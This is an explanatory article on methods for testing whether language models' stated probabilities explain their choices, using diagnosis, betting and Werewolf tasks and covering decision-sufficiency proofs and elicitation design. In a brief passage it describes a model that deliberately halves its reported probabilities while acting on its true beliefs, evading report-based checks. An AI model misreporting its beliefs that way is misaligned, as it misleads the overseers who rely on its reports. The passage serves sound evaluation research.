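# Do language models' stated probabilities explain their choices? How to test it and what the tests show

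## What it would take for a stated probability to explain a choice

People now ask large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, for help with decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as whether to test a patient for a disease or which player to accuse in a game of hidden roles. A user can ask a model how likely the patient is to have the disease. The model's answer is called its elicited probability, or report. A user can also ask only what to do. We need evidence before we can treat a model's report as the reason for its action, as we naturally would with a doctor who mentions a fair chance of kidney disease and then orders a test. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that the number may be just one more piece of text, unconnected to anything else the model outputs.

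One of their examples is a medical agent, built on a language model, that asks patients too few follow-up questions. It may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may treat every question as a burden on the patient. These problems have different remedies, and the agent's reports can help a developer choose between them only if the reports reflect what drives its behaviour.

### One patient, one number

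In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models to decide whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, using patient records from a US national health survey. Suppose a model reads one patient's description and puts the chance of disease at 15%. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and recommends the test.

Nothing is inconsistent so far, and nothing would be if the model had advised against the test. A choice depends on how likely the chooser thinks the disease is and also on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let a false alarm, which here means testing a healthy patient, cost one unit. Let a missed case cost r units, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, then testing has an expected cost of 1 − p and not testing has an expected cost of rp. Testing is the better choice, or at least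 no worse, when 1 − p ≤ rp, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At a probability of 15%, the expected loss is 0.85 units with the test and 0.60 without it, so the model should advise against testing. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10% and the expected loss without the test rises to 1.35, so the same 15% justifies testing.

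A bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise has the same threshold, because it should be accepted when rp ≥ 1 − p. Smolin and Wilder use this equivalence to write matched instructions, setting r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

The calculation can also be used to infer preferences from a choice. A model that reports 15% and recommends the test acts as if a missed case were at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.85 divided by 0.15). If it reports 15% and does not recommend the test, the ratio is at most 5.7. Both inferences assume that the reported probability is sincere, so they can't show whether it is. Philosophers have long known this problem. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, which depend on each other. On his account, to believe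 something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, and to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

Even when the odds are explicit, refusing a favorable bet doesn't necessarily contradict a stated probability. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1. That bet gains points on average if the event's probability is above 33.3%, and at 60% the average gain is 0.8 points for each point risked. A sufficiently risk-averse person who believed the 60% figure would still turn the bet down.

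Suppose the model reports 30% for a second patient and advises against the test. That advice makes sense only if a missed case is at most 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while the recommendation at 15% needed a ratio of at least 5.7. No single ratio fits both choices. So a tester can check whether a model's choices fit its reported probabilities, but doing so requires comparing many cases, and a single case is hardly ever enough.

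### Calibrated, coherent, or the reason for the choice

Most research on models' stated probabilities has tested whether they are accurate, and in particular whether they are calibrated. If a model is calibrated, then about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of illness, for example, turn out to be ill. Other work tests whether the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability, so that the chance of disease and the chance of no disease add up to 100%. Whether the probabilities explain the model's choices is a third question, and a model can fail any one of these three tests while passing the other two.

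In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have a 10% risk of kidney disease and the other half have a 30% risk. A missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for testing is 20%. Each of the three models below tests exactly the high-risk half.

| Model | Reported chance of disease (low-risk half / high-risk half) | Reported chance of no disease | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
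| Inflated | 15% / 60% | 85% / 40% | Calibration |
| Contradictory | 10% / 30% | 80% / 80% | Coherence |
| Withholding | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% | Explaining the choice |

The inflated model overstates the risk for everyone, and by a lot for the high-risk half. But its stated probabilities are consistent with each other, and anyone who knows them can predict whom it tests. Yamin and colleagues describe such a decision maker as wrong "in good faith".

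The contradictory model gives exactly the right probabilities of disease. It always gives 80% for no disease, which is also calibrated because 80% of the clinic's patients are healthy. But its two probabilities for the same patient add up to 90% or 110%. Its choices always follow the probability it gives for disease.

A standard check of the withholding model's reports would find nothing wrong. Twenty percent of the patients are ill, as it reports, and its probabilities of 20 and 80 percent add up to 100. But it sends precisely the riskier patients for the test, so somewhere in its processing it distinguishes the two halves, and its reports leave that out. Its choices are therefore a better guide to who is ill than its stated probabilities. Training could produce a similar model. Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an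 assistant, may lead a model to state distorted probabilities while other quantities govern its decisions.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the probabilistic predictions of any next-word predictor must be incoherent, which exposes it to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that look fair by its own probabilities but together are certain to lose money. He also argues that its preferences between actions must be circular, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he is right, no language model exactly fits any standard theory of rational choice. But a given model might depart from such a theory only slightly, and its stated probabilities might then still explain nearly all of its choices.

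### Why paying for honesty does not carry over

Economists who want a person's honest probability usually pay for it. The simplest method offers a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, and takes the person's pick as the event they think likelier. To get an actual number, researchers use a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set it out, a person who announces the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Someone whose real belief is p can then expect

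$$1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

dollars. The announcement affects only the last term, and that term does least damage when x equals p. With a real belief of 15%, the honest answer earns about 87 cents on average and an announcement of 50% earns 75.

The method works because the researcher knows that the person wants more money and can provide it. Neither condition holds for a language model. A tester can describe a payment in the prompt, but, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, the model cannot receive it, and it is unclear that the model would care about money even if it could. The speaker in Jessica Hullman's satirical seminar dialogue, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), concedes the same point, but adds that models do learn under a scoring rule, since the standard training loss for predicting the next word is one. Later fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt then pull their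 answers towards other goals. Any incentives that shaped the stated probability were mostly set before the test began.

Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of announcing a scoring rule by asking for the same probabilities twice, once plainly and once with a statement that squared error would determine the score. For GPT-5, at both high and minimal reasoning effort, and for DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of answers differed about as much as repeated answers to the plain question did. They differed a good deal more for Llama-4 Scout, the smallest model in the study. This suggests that the stronger models' answers are not very sensitive to this change in wording. It does not show that the rule worked as an incentive, because a model that ignored the statement about scoring would produce the same result.

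It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people often do not meet. People's reported beliefs change with how they are asked, a point Hullman's speaker makes repeatedly, and Yamin and colleagues note that researchers often judge a method of asking by how well the beliefs it yields predict what people do. Models are easier to test in one respect, because asking a person for a probability can change what that person does next, whereas a tester can ask a model for a probability and for a choice in separate conversations that do not affect each other. The tester can also repeat each question as often as the budget allows. Repeating the choice question gives an estimate of the choice probability, which is how often the model takes a given action on the same or similar cases.

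### An agent that mostly takes the better option

Yamin and colleagues therefore ask whether there are any preferences under which a roughly rational agent, with the reported probability as its real belief, would choose as the model does. They don't try to identify the model's actual preferences. "Roughly rational" needs a precise definition because a strict maximizer of expected utility would give the same answer every time unless two options tied exactly, while a language model asked the same question 20 times may well recommend the test only 13 times.

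Their answer is the perturbed utility maximizer, a type of agent from economics that chooses mostly, but not always, the action with the highest expected utility. For each case x it settles on a list of choice probabilities q(x), one for each action, that solves

$$q(x) = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left\{ \sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\, u(a,\theta) - C(\lambda) \right\}.$$

Here θ is the true outcome (disease or no disease), P(θ | x) is the agent's belief about it after reading the case, and u(a, θ) is the value to the agent of taking action a when the outcome is θ. The symbol λ stands for any candidate list of choice probabilities. Without the last term, the penalty C, the agent would put all its probability on the best action. C is strictly convex, so exactly one list is best, and in the usual examples it discourages putting all the probability on one action. The definition also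 excludes an agent for whom the relative values of the actions are the same in every case, since its beliefs could not affect its choices.

The best-known special case takes C to be the negative entropy, the sum of λ log λ over the actions, which is lowest when the probabilities are even. The solution is then the softmax, or logit, rule: the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For the kidney test with r = 4, the expected advantage of testing over not testing is 5p − 1, so

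$$\Pr(\text{test}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5p-1)}}.$$

The table gives the result for several beliefs, with the costs as above and then with both costs ten times as large.

| Believed chance of disease | Tests, costs of 1 and 4 | Tests, costs of 10 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% of the time | 1% |
| 15% | 44% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 62% | 99% |

The threshold is 20% in both columns, and higher stakes only make the switch from refusing the test to recommending it sharper. At the lower stakes, an agent asked once about each patient will recommend the test for the 15% patient and refuse it for the 30% patient about one time in six. A tester has to look at frequencies, because a single pair of answers that seems to clash may be due to chance.

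Another version of the penalty applies when the agent departs from a default way of behaving. This penalty resembles the objective that developers use in much of the fine-tuning of language models. Other versions describe agents that prepare for the worst case, agents that limit how much attention they use, and agents whose preferences depend partly on something the tester cannot see. The class is deliberately broad, so a model that fits no agent in it has failed an easy test.

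The tests rest on two properties of any agent in the class. The first is decision-sufficiency: once the agent's belief is known, its action gives no further information about the true outcome, because the case affects the choice only through that belief. The second is monotonicity: as the agent's believed probability of an event rises, its choice probabilities must shift towards the actions with higher utility if the event is true.

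Both would be empty if the utility u could depend on the description x, so u may depend only on the action and the outcome. Without this restriction, a tester could credit the model with wanting to do, for each patient, exactly what it does for that patient. Those preferences would account for any behaviour, even that of a program that assigns tests by the first letter of the surname, and would need no beliefs about disease. Wilder, a co-author of both test papers, argues more generally in the essay *do llms have beliefs* that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalize anything an agent does, so calling it a believer is informative only relative to a standard of how a rational agent would behave.

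One drawback of the restriction is that the effect of a preference can be counted as part of a model's belief. Someone might reasonably think a missed case is worse in a patient of 30 than in one of 85. A model with that preference would test younger patients at lower probabilities of disease. Unless its reported probabilities already captured everything that age reveals about the disease, its choices would then give information about who is ill that the reports don't. Yamin and colleagues adopt the defensible convention of counting this information as part of the model's belief, because someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether it came from a belief or a preference.

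### Would that make it a belief?

If a model's choices fit its reports in this sense, whether it believes what it reports depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by its behaviour, and require no particular internal mechanism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose 2025 paper applies the view to ChatGPT, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that "well enough" means the beliefs and desires should form a coherent and fairly simple set, and the predictions should be accurate, powerful and tractable. The view descends from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the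 fullest sense of the word a believer".

The standing objection to inferring beliefs from successful prediction is that an observer could predict a thermometer's readings by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to show it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's reply, which is that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this test, but whether a language model passes is an open question. Studies that infer one belief from many answers also face the question of how much successful prediction would show.

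Interpretationism also raises a problem for tests that take the report from one conversation and the choice from another. Goldstein and Lederman accept that no one set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behaviour in all its conversations. Writers on the subject therefore tend to attribute beliefs to the model as it runs in a single conversation. Using separate conversations keeps the answers from influencing each other, but on this view it also means that they come from two different believers. Comparing them makes sense only if both believers form the same belief from the same description. If they don't, a mismatch between report and choice need not mean that the report is inaccurate.

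Herrmann and Levinstein start with a model's internal representations. They grant that many accounts of belief do not require any, but they argue that with language models we have little behaviour to study and complete access to the internal workings, while with people we have the reverse. The claim about behaviour is weaker now. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents built around a language model that form plans and carry them out over days in a simulated town, and testers can collect as much evidence about choices as they want by questioning a model repeatedly. Complete access is still a real advantage, but for a closed commercial model usually only the developer has it.

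What Herrmann and Levinstein look for is a pattern in the network's activity that marks a statement as true or false, or with some degree of confidence. They propose four standards for calling such a pattern belief-like, all of them matters of degree:

- Accuracy: the pattern should mostly mark statements correctly where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, work for compound statements, and give the same verdict when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
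- Uniformity: one method of reading the pattern should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the pattern in working out what to output.

Their earlier work provides evidence that accuracy alone is too weak a test. They took a reading method that scored over 80% on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the method had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

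Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as applying the standard of use to the reported number instead of an internal pattern. Unlike Herrmann and Levinstein, they treat accuracy and coherence as separate from use, because an agent can act on beliefs that are false or inconsistent. Both papers face the difficulty raised by the first patient when they test for use. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both a system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, though the two will produce very different text. An experimenter can check for use directly by pushing the internal pattern from "true" towards "false" and seeing whether the model's answers get worse in the way a false belief would make them worse.

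Passing a test that uses only reports and choices would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model could halve every probability before reporting it, so that it reports 15% when it believes 30%, and test a patient whenever its real belief reaches 20%. Its choices would fit its reports perfectly, because halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information. An observer would see the model start testing at a reported 10% and conclude from the threshold formula that it considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, when the true figure is four. A calibration check might show that the reports are too low, but not that the model acts on higher probabilities. To establish that, the observer would have to know how the model weighs the two errors, or look inside the network.

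## Collecting stated probabilities and choices that can be compared

To test whether a model's stated probabilities explain its choices, a tester needs a table with four columns: the case, the probability the model states, the action it chooses, and the true outcome, which the model never sees. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, the February version of their paper, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such tables for four diagnosis tasks and four models: GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, GPT-5 at minimal effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. For each task, they drew 200 cases and asked each model each question five times. What the results can mean depends largely on seemingly minor decisions, such as how to word a question or whether to ask two questions in the same conversation.

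### Cases with known outcomes

A tester could check monotonicity on patients whose true condition nobody knows, because the test only compares reports with choices. Decision-sufficiency concerns what choices reveal about the true condition, so the tester must know that condition to check it.

| Task | What the model judges | Source of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Moderate or worse structural heart disease | Electrocardiogram and heart-ultrasound records from over 100,000 patient encounters at Columbia University Medical Center |
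| Diabetes | Diabetes or prediabetes | A telephone health survey of US residents |
| Fever | A child's temperature of at least 99°F by mouth or 100°F rectally | A probability model built by a specialist in children's medicine |
| Crying | Colic in an infant | A second model by the same specialist |

All four tasks use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with tables that give the chance of each value of a variable for every combination of values of the variables feeding into it. For heart disease and diabetes, Yamin and colleagues estimated the tables from the data and left out any combination of patient characteristics shared by fewer than 100 people. A network also gives the correct probability for a partial description, such as a male inpatient aged 50 to 69 with one particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. The tester therefore knows the correct probability as well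 as whether the patient was ill.

Knowing the correct probabilities also lets the tester choose a useful mix of patients. In the heart task, the sampled cases cover the range from 0 to 1 roughly evenly. If nearly every patient had a risk between 5% and 10%, a model would report much the same probability and make much the same choice for all of them, leaving too little variation for either test. However, the results describe an artificial population and might be different for a clinic's patients.

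In three of the tasks, the outcomes are only loosely "known". The diabetes survey records whether people say a doctor has told them they have the condition, while the prompt asks whether the patient has it, so an undiagnosed diabetic counts as healthy. That would distort a check of calibration but matters less for a test of sufficiency. If a belief about the disease is all that drives both the stated probability and the choice, the choice can't add information about the diagnosis beyond what the stated probability provides. For fever and crying, the outcomes come from the specialist's model and not from real children. The authors also couldn't release those two networks because of data-sharing restrictions, so other researchers could rerun only half of the study.

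### Asking for the number

The standard probability prompt describes the patient in one sentence, asks how probable the condition is, and requires an answer of exactly two lines, with one number for "No" and one for "Yes". It includes a sample answer with 0.50 on both lines.

Small features of this prompt could affect a model's answers. Asking for both numbers together lets the model easily make them add up to one, which could hide incoherence that separate questions would expose. The sample answer might pull an unsure model's answer towards the middle. Because the prompt bans extra text, a model can reason first only if it does so before its visible answer. Smolin and Wilder ask for the reasoning first and then the probability. They describe each kidney patient with a dozen facts, including estimated daily sodium intake.

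No wording is neutral, so it helps to know how much the wording changes the answer. Yamin and colleagues tested three different openings before the standard question. They told the model that it would be scored by squared error, that it would be scored by absolute error, or that it should use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is and updating on the evidence. The table shows how much each opening typically changed the answer (the square root of the average squared difference), averaged over the four tasks. A value of 0.07 is seven percentage points.

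| Model | Spread of repeated answers to the standard question | Change when told of squared error | Change when told of absolute error | Change when told to reason as a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.203 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.266 |

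The earlier finding about squared error is based on these figures. GPT-5 at high effort moved by 0.070, less than its spread of 0.089, while Llama-4 Scout moved by 0.218, more than its spread of 0.097.

This comparison slightly favors the models, because the spread describes single answers, whereas the changes are differences between averages of five answers, which vary less. If the wording made no difference, two such averages for GPT-5 at high effort would typically differ by about 0.089 × √(2/5), or 0.056. The observed change of 0.070 is slightly larger, so the announcement may have had a small real effect. The same calculation gives 0.057 for DeepSeek-R1, against an observed 0.095. It gives 0.061 for Llama-4 Scout, where the observed change is far too large to be noise.

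Under the absolute-error prompt, a forecaster can lower its expected loss by misreporting its belief. Someone who believes 30% and says 30% can expect a loss of 0.42, while saying 0% lowers the expected loss to 0.30. An agent that cared about the announced score would therefore answer 0 whenever its belief was below one half and 1 whenever it was above. GPT-5 at high effort did not do this, and its answers moved by only 0.063. Llama-4 Scout moved by almost the same amount under both scoring rules, which suggests that it was reacting to the presence of a stern preamble and not to what the preamble said about scoring. These results give little sign that any of the models treated the announced score as a payoff.

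The Bayesian instruction changed every model's answers more than either scoring rule did, and mostly made them less accurate. The typical distance from the correct probability rose from 0.227 to 0.278 for GPT-5 at high effort and from 0.219 to 0.273 for DeepSeek-R1. Only Llama-4 Scout improved, with its distance falling from 0.343 to 0.278. A model can pass a test with one prompt and fail it with another, so a test result applies only to the probabilities stated in response to the prompt used.

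### Probabilities that change with the prize

Economists expect a related kind of stability from people. If someone really has a probability for rain tomorrow, it shouldn't depend on how much money they would win if it rains. *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?* (Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame, 2022) calls this property prize independence and reports the first experiments designed to test it.

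Their online subjects chose between two boxes of 20 balls, knowing that a red ball would win them a prize. One box was half open, with three red and seven yellow balls visible and the other ten hidden. The other box was always fully open and had from 2 to 14 red balls. Subjects made seven such choices for each of three prizes ($1, $5 and $20), all on one page, where they could compare and change their answers.

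Someone who prefers the half-open box to an open box with 6 red balls out of 20, but prefers an open box with 8 red balls to the half-open box, puts the half-open box's chance of winning between 30% and 40%. If the same person, when the prize is $20, switches to the open box only once it has 10 red balls, the implied chance is between 40% and 50%, and no single probability fits both sets of choices. The instructions told subjects to pick the box they thought had more red balls, which doesn't depend on the prize.

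Two thirds of the subjects switched at different points for different prizes. Among those who paid attention, understood the instructions and handled basic probability well, about half still did.

Yamin and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to demand perfect consistency from models, which seems fair. But the human and model experiments measured consistency differently, so their results don't show that GPT-5 does better than people. The human experiment inferred probabilities from choices between boxes at each prize level, while the model experiment compared the probabilities GPT-5 stated under different announcements about scoring. A closer counterpart to the human experiment would have a model choose between a bet on the patient's illness and a bet on drawing a red ball from a box with a known number of them, then vary the prize.

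### What counts as a choice

The decision prompt in the diagnosis study repeats the patient's description and asks for two lines. On one, the model states whether it can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition. On the other, it gives the answer it would choose if it had to, "Yes" for likely or "No" for not likely. Yamin and colleagues turn these lines into one of three actions. If the model says it can't decide, they count that as deferring. Otherwise, they count its "Yes" or "No" as its diagnosis.

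The prompt mentions no treatment, cost or consequence. In ordinary English "likely" means something like "more likely than not", so if a model answers "Yes" at 60% and "No" at 40%, its "choice" may just be its stated probability rounded to a yes or no.

Whether a diagnosis counts as an action matters most when the diagnoses fit the reported probabilities. A fit shows that two ways of asking about the same patient agree, which is useful to know but is little evidence of what the model would do when something is at stake. A poor fit is harder to explain away. If a one-word diagnosis contains information about who is ill that the reported probability lacks, then that probability is incomplete whether or not the diagnosis counts as an action.

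The probability at which a model switches from "No" to "Yes" helps show whether its answers take consequences into account. Doctors order a cheap, harmless test even when the probability of disease is well below 50%, but they wait for much stronger evidence before risky surgery. If a model switches at 50% for every condition, however serious, its answers are probably only descriptions of the patient.

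A model's decision to defer may also depend on more than its probability. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.3 for deferring, an expected-utility maximizer defers whenever the probability is between 30% and 70%. The study treats deferral as an action with its own penalty, but the prompt asks whether the model is *able* to decide, and a model could reasonably answer by considering how much it has been told. A careful adviser might put the probability at 50% both after a full examination and when told only the patient's age and sex, yet decide in one case and defer in the other. The sample answer could also influence the model, since it shows a model that can't decide but leans towards "Yes".

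Smolin and Wilder use prompts that are closer to acts with consequences:

| Type of prompt | What the model must answer | What it is told about the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Is the patient likely to have the condition? | Nothing |
| Recommendation | Should this patient have a screening test for kidney disease? | Nothing, but a test implies costs and benefits |
| Vote | In the last vote of a game of Werewolf, would you eliminate this player? | The rules of the game |
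| Bet | Would you recommend accepting a bet that the patient has the disease? | Points won or lost in each case |

A recommendation to screen differs from a diagnosis because it makes sense to screen someone who is probably healthy if missing a case would be bad enough. The perturbed utility framework is well suited here because it does not assume particular utilities for the agent.

Werewolf is a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a real game between language models from one player's position, then considers a vote against a named opponent. The prompt calls this the final vote so that the model has no reason to wait for more evidence in the next round. But the vote is hypothetical, and the prompt tells the model that the question isn't necessarily about its next move in the game.

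The bet states its payoffs, so a tester can calculate the probability at which a model should accept. But stating the payoffs also changes what the task measures. A model that has read the odds can estimate a probability in its written reasoning, work out the threshold and compare the two, which shows that it can apply a decision rule when given the inputs. Only prompts without stated payoffs test whether the model's stated probabilities explain its choices when nobody mentions odds, which is closer to what a hospital or developer wants to know. Neither type of prompt is enough alone. The bet is still a request for advice, with no points won or lost, and none of the prompts lets the model actually order a test.

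### One conversation or two

Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate context windows. A context window is all the text a model has to work from when it answers. If a tester asked for the probability and then the decision in the same conversation, even a model with no settled estimate for the patient could write "15%" and then pick whatever action goes with 15%, so the two would agree perfectly. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the model could then produce a number that fits the decision.

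Asking for the probability and the choice in separate conversations has its own drawback, because the two answers can come from different lines of reasoning. Models often write out some reasoning before they answer, and because they generate text partly at random, they can reach different views about the same patient in each conversation.

Smolin and Wilder measured how large this effect is. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each of three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments). For each case, they asked the model how likely the event was and told it to write out its reasoning, without asking for a number. They sampled this step five times to get five different passages of reasoning, which they call prefixes. After each prefix, they asked for a numerical probability five times, so each model produced 25 reports per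 case and 750 per domain.

Answers that followed the same reasoning prefix were more alike than answers that followed different ones, so the reasoning did make a difference. The prefix typically accounted for about half of the variance in a case's reports. If the 25 reports on one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, an even split means a standard deviation of about 7 points between prefixes and about 7 among answers after the same prefix, since 7² + 7² is roughly 10². With a decision threshold of 20%, the model might report about 13% in one run and advise against a test, then report about 27% in another and recommend it. In both runs the model would be reporting sincerely and acting on its report, but a tester who paired the report from one run with the choice from the other would see a conflict.

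A follow-up experiment used 20 prefixes per case and asked for both probabilities and decisions after each. Smolin and Wilder then predicted a run's decisions from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions. Evidence from the same prefix generally gave better predictions, sometimes substantially better, than evidence from a different prefix for the same case. Evidence from a different prefix usually still helped. Different runs of one model evidently have much in common, though the reasoning in a single run can make its answers differ from the others.

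A tester has to decide whether to study the model's general behavior or a single run. A hospital considering a model for thousands of future patients cares about general behavior, so the tester can ask for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations and average over repetitions. Someone supervising an agent halfway through a task wants to know whether the probability stated in that run explains the agent's next step. A branching design is better for this. The tester copies the conversation at the point where the reasoning ends, then asks for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other. Both answers follow from the same reasoning, and neither can influence the other.

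The branching design also has limits. The tester must be able to replay the model's reasoning word for word, which is often impossible with commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. The shared reasoning in these experiments was also about how likely the event was, and a model that has just reasoned about likelihood may give it more weight when choosing than it would if asked only for a decision.

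### How many cases and how many repetitions

Five repetitions estimate a model's average reported probability fairly well but its choice probability poorly. For GPT-5 at high effort, single reports have a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, so an average of five has a standard error of about four points. If the same model recommends a test half the time, its observed frequency over five attempts has a standard error of 22 points and can only be a multiple of 20%. Reducing that error to five points would take 100 repetitions per patient, so in practice testers pool patients with similar reports and estimate one choice probability for the group.

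Repetition also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. Yamin and colleagues have 1,000 rows for each model and task, from 200 cases repeated five times, but only 200 patients with one outcome each. A statistical model fitted to four of a patient's rows and tested on the fifth could do well just by identifying the patient from the other rows. Yamin and colleagues prevent this by keeping each patient's five rows together, in either the fitting data or the test data. Pairing a single noisy report with a single choice can also make the report look less informative than it is, which is one source of false alarms.

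A fixed budget can go toward more cases, which add outcomes, or more repetitions, which make the measurements of existing cases less noisy. Smolin and Wilder chose more cases for their main study, using 500 per domain and collecting one answer to each prompt. In either design, the expense comes from querying the models. The four-task study's main comparison of reports and diagnoses needs 32,000 answers (four tasks, four models, 200 cases, five repetitions, two questions). The whole project cost roughly $10,000 in access fees, while the analysis took minutes on an ordinary processor.

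Some answers will be unusable. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if a program could read all of the model's answers to it. GPT-5.6 Terra lost no cases, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf games and about 20% of its forecasting cases. If a model tends to break the required format on long or confusing cases, the remaining cases are easier than the original sample, and the model's stated probabilities and choices may agree better on them than on the excluded ones.

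## Testing whether choices reveal information the report leaves out

The withholding model in the hypothetical clinic reported a 20% chance of kidney disease for every patient, then sent only the riskier half for the test. A tester with the four-column table can detect such a model without knowing its preferences. The tester takes patients with the same reported probability, groups them by the model's choice, and counts how many in each group had the disease. If the disease was clearly more common in one group, the choices contained information about it that the reported probabilities lacked.

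### The condition and its proof

Write R for the reported probability, A for the action and θ for the true outcome, with θ = 1 for an ill patient and θ = 0 for a healthy one. Decision-sufficiency requires, for every action a and every report r,

$$\Pr(A=a \mid R=r,\ \theta=1) = \Pr(A=a \mid R=r,\ \theta=0).$$

Among all the patients to whom a model gives 15%, it must recommend the test as often for the healthy ones as for the ill ones. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Bayes' rule turns it into an equivalent statement about outcomes:

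$$\Pr(\theta=1 \mid R=r,\ A=a) = \Pr(\theta=1 \mid R=r).$$

In this form, learning the action doesn't change the chance that a patient with report r is ill. That chance is the actual frequency of illness among these patients, which may be quite different from r. Yamin and colleagues checked the first equation in the February version of their paper and the second in the later version, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

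The proof that a perturbed utility maximizer satisfies the condition takes four steps.

1. The case affects the choice only through the belief. In the formula that defines the agent, the description x appears in one place, the belief P(θ | x). Neither the utility u nor the penalty C depends on x, and because C is strictly convex, each belief has exactly one best list of choice probabilities. Call that list g(b) for an agent with belief b. Two patients about whom the agent has the same belief get the same list, however different their descriptions.
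2. The outcome has no other route to the choice. The agent reads the description but never sees the outcome, and it draws its action at random from g(b). Given the description, it takes action a with probability g_a(b) whether or not the patient is ill.
3. Now group all the patients about whom the agent has belief b. The ill ones may have a different mix of descriptions from the healthy ones. That makes no difference, because g_a(b) is the same number for every description in the group. The agent therefore takes action a equally often for the ill and the healthy patients in it.
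4. Suppose the report is the belief, so that R = b in every case. Step 3 is then the first equation above. If a tester finds that the equation fails, no perturbed utility maximizer who believed the reported probabilities could have made those choices.

Yamin and colleagues proved the result in the February version for a slightly different agent, which adds a random bonus to each action's value and then chooses the action with the highest total. The proof has the same structure and requires the bonuses to be unrelated to the case and its outcome. This requirement corresponds to the random draw in step 2.

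None of the steps requires the belief to be correct. An agent that gives every infant a 90% chance of colic when half of them have it will pass the test, since it treats all the infants alike. Step 4 requires only that someone who knew the report could work out the belief, so the two can differ. This is why the test doesn't detect the model that halves every probability before reporting it.

### Why the model's preferences do not matter

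The proof holds for any fixed values of u. A missed case could be four times as bad as a false alarm, four hundred times as bad, or less bad, and the agent would still treat patients alike when its beliefs about them are alike. A failed test therefore rules out every set of preferences that depends only on the action and the outcome.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same diagnosis tasks and models to estimate how each model weighs false alarms, missed cases and deferrals, which the sufficiency test can't do. The method assumes that a model assigns a penalty to each of these three outcomes and that its choice probabilities follow the logit rule. It then finds the penalties that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because multiplying all of them by ten and making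 the choices ten times as noisy would predict the same behaviour. If the fitted penalties predict a model's choices badly, the fault may lie in the reported probabilities, in the three-penalty description or in the logit rule, so this method can't test whether the reports leave out information.

Risk aversion doesn't upset the sufficiency test either. In standard theory, someone who is averse to risk values a second thousand dollars less than the first, and that preference is already part of u. Prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, adds a second way to depart from the expected value. On this theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The agent replaces each probability P in its calculation with a decision weight w(P), so that it values action a at

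$$\sum_\theta w\big(P(\theta \mid x)\big)\, u(a,\theta).$$

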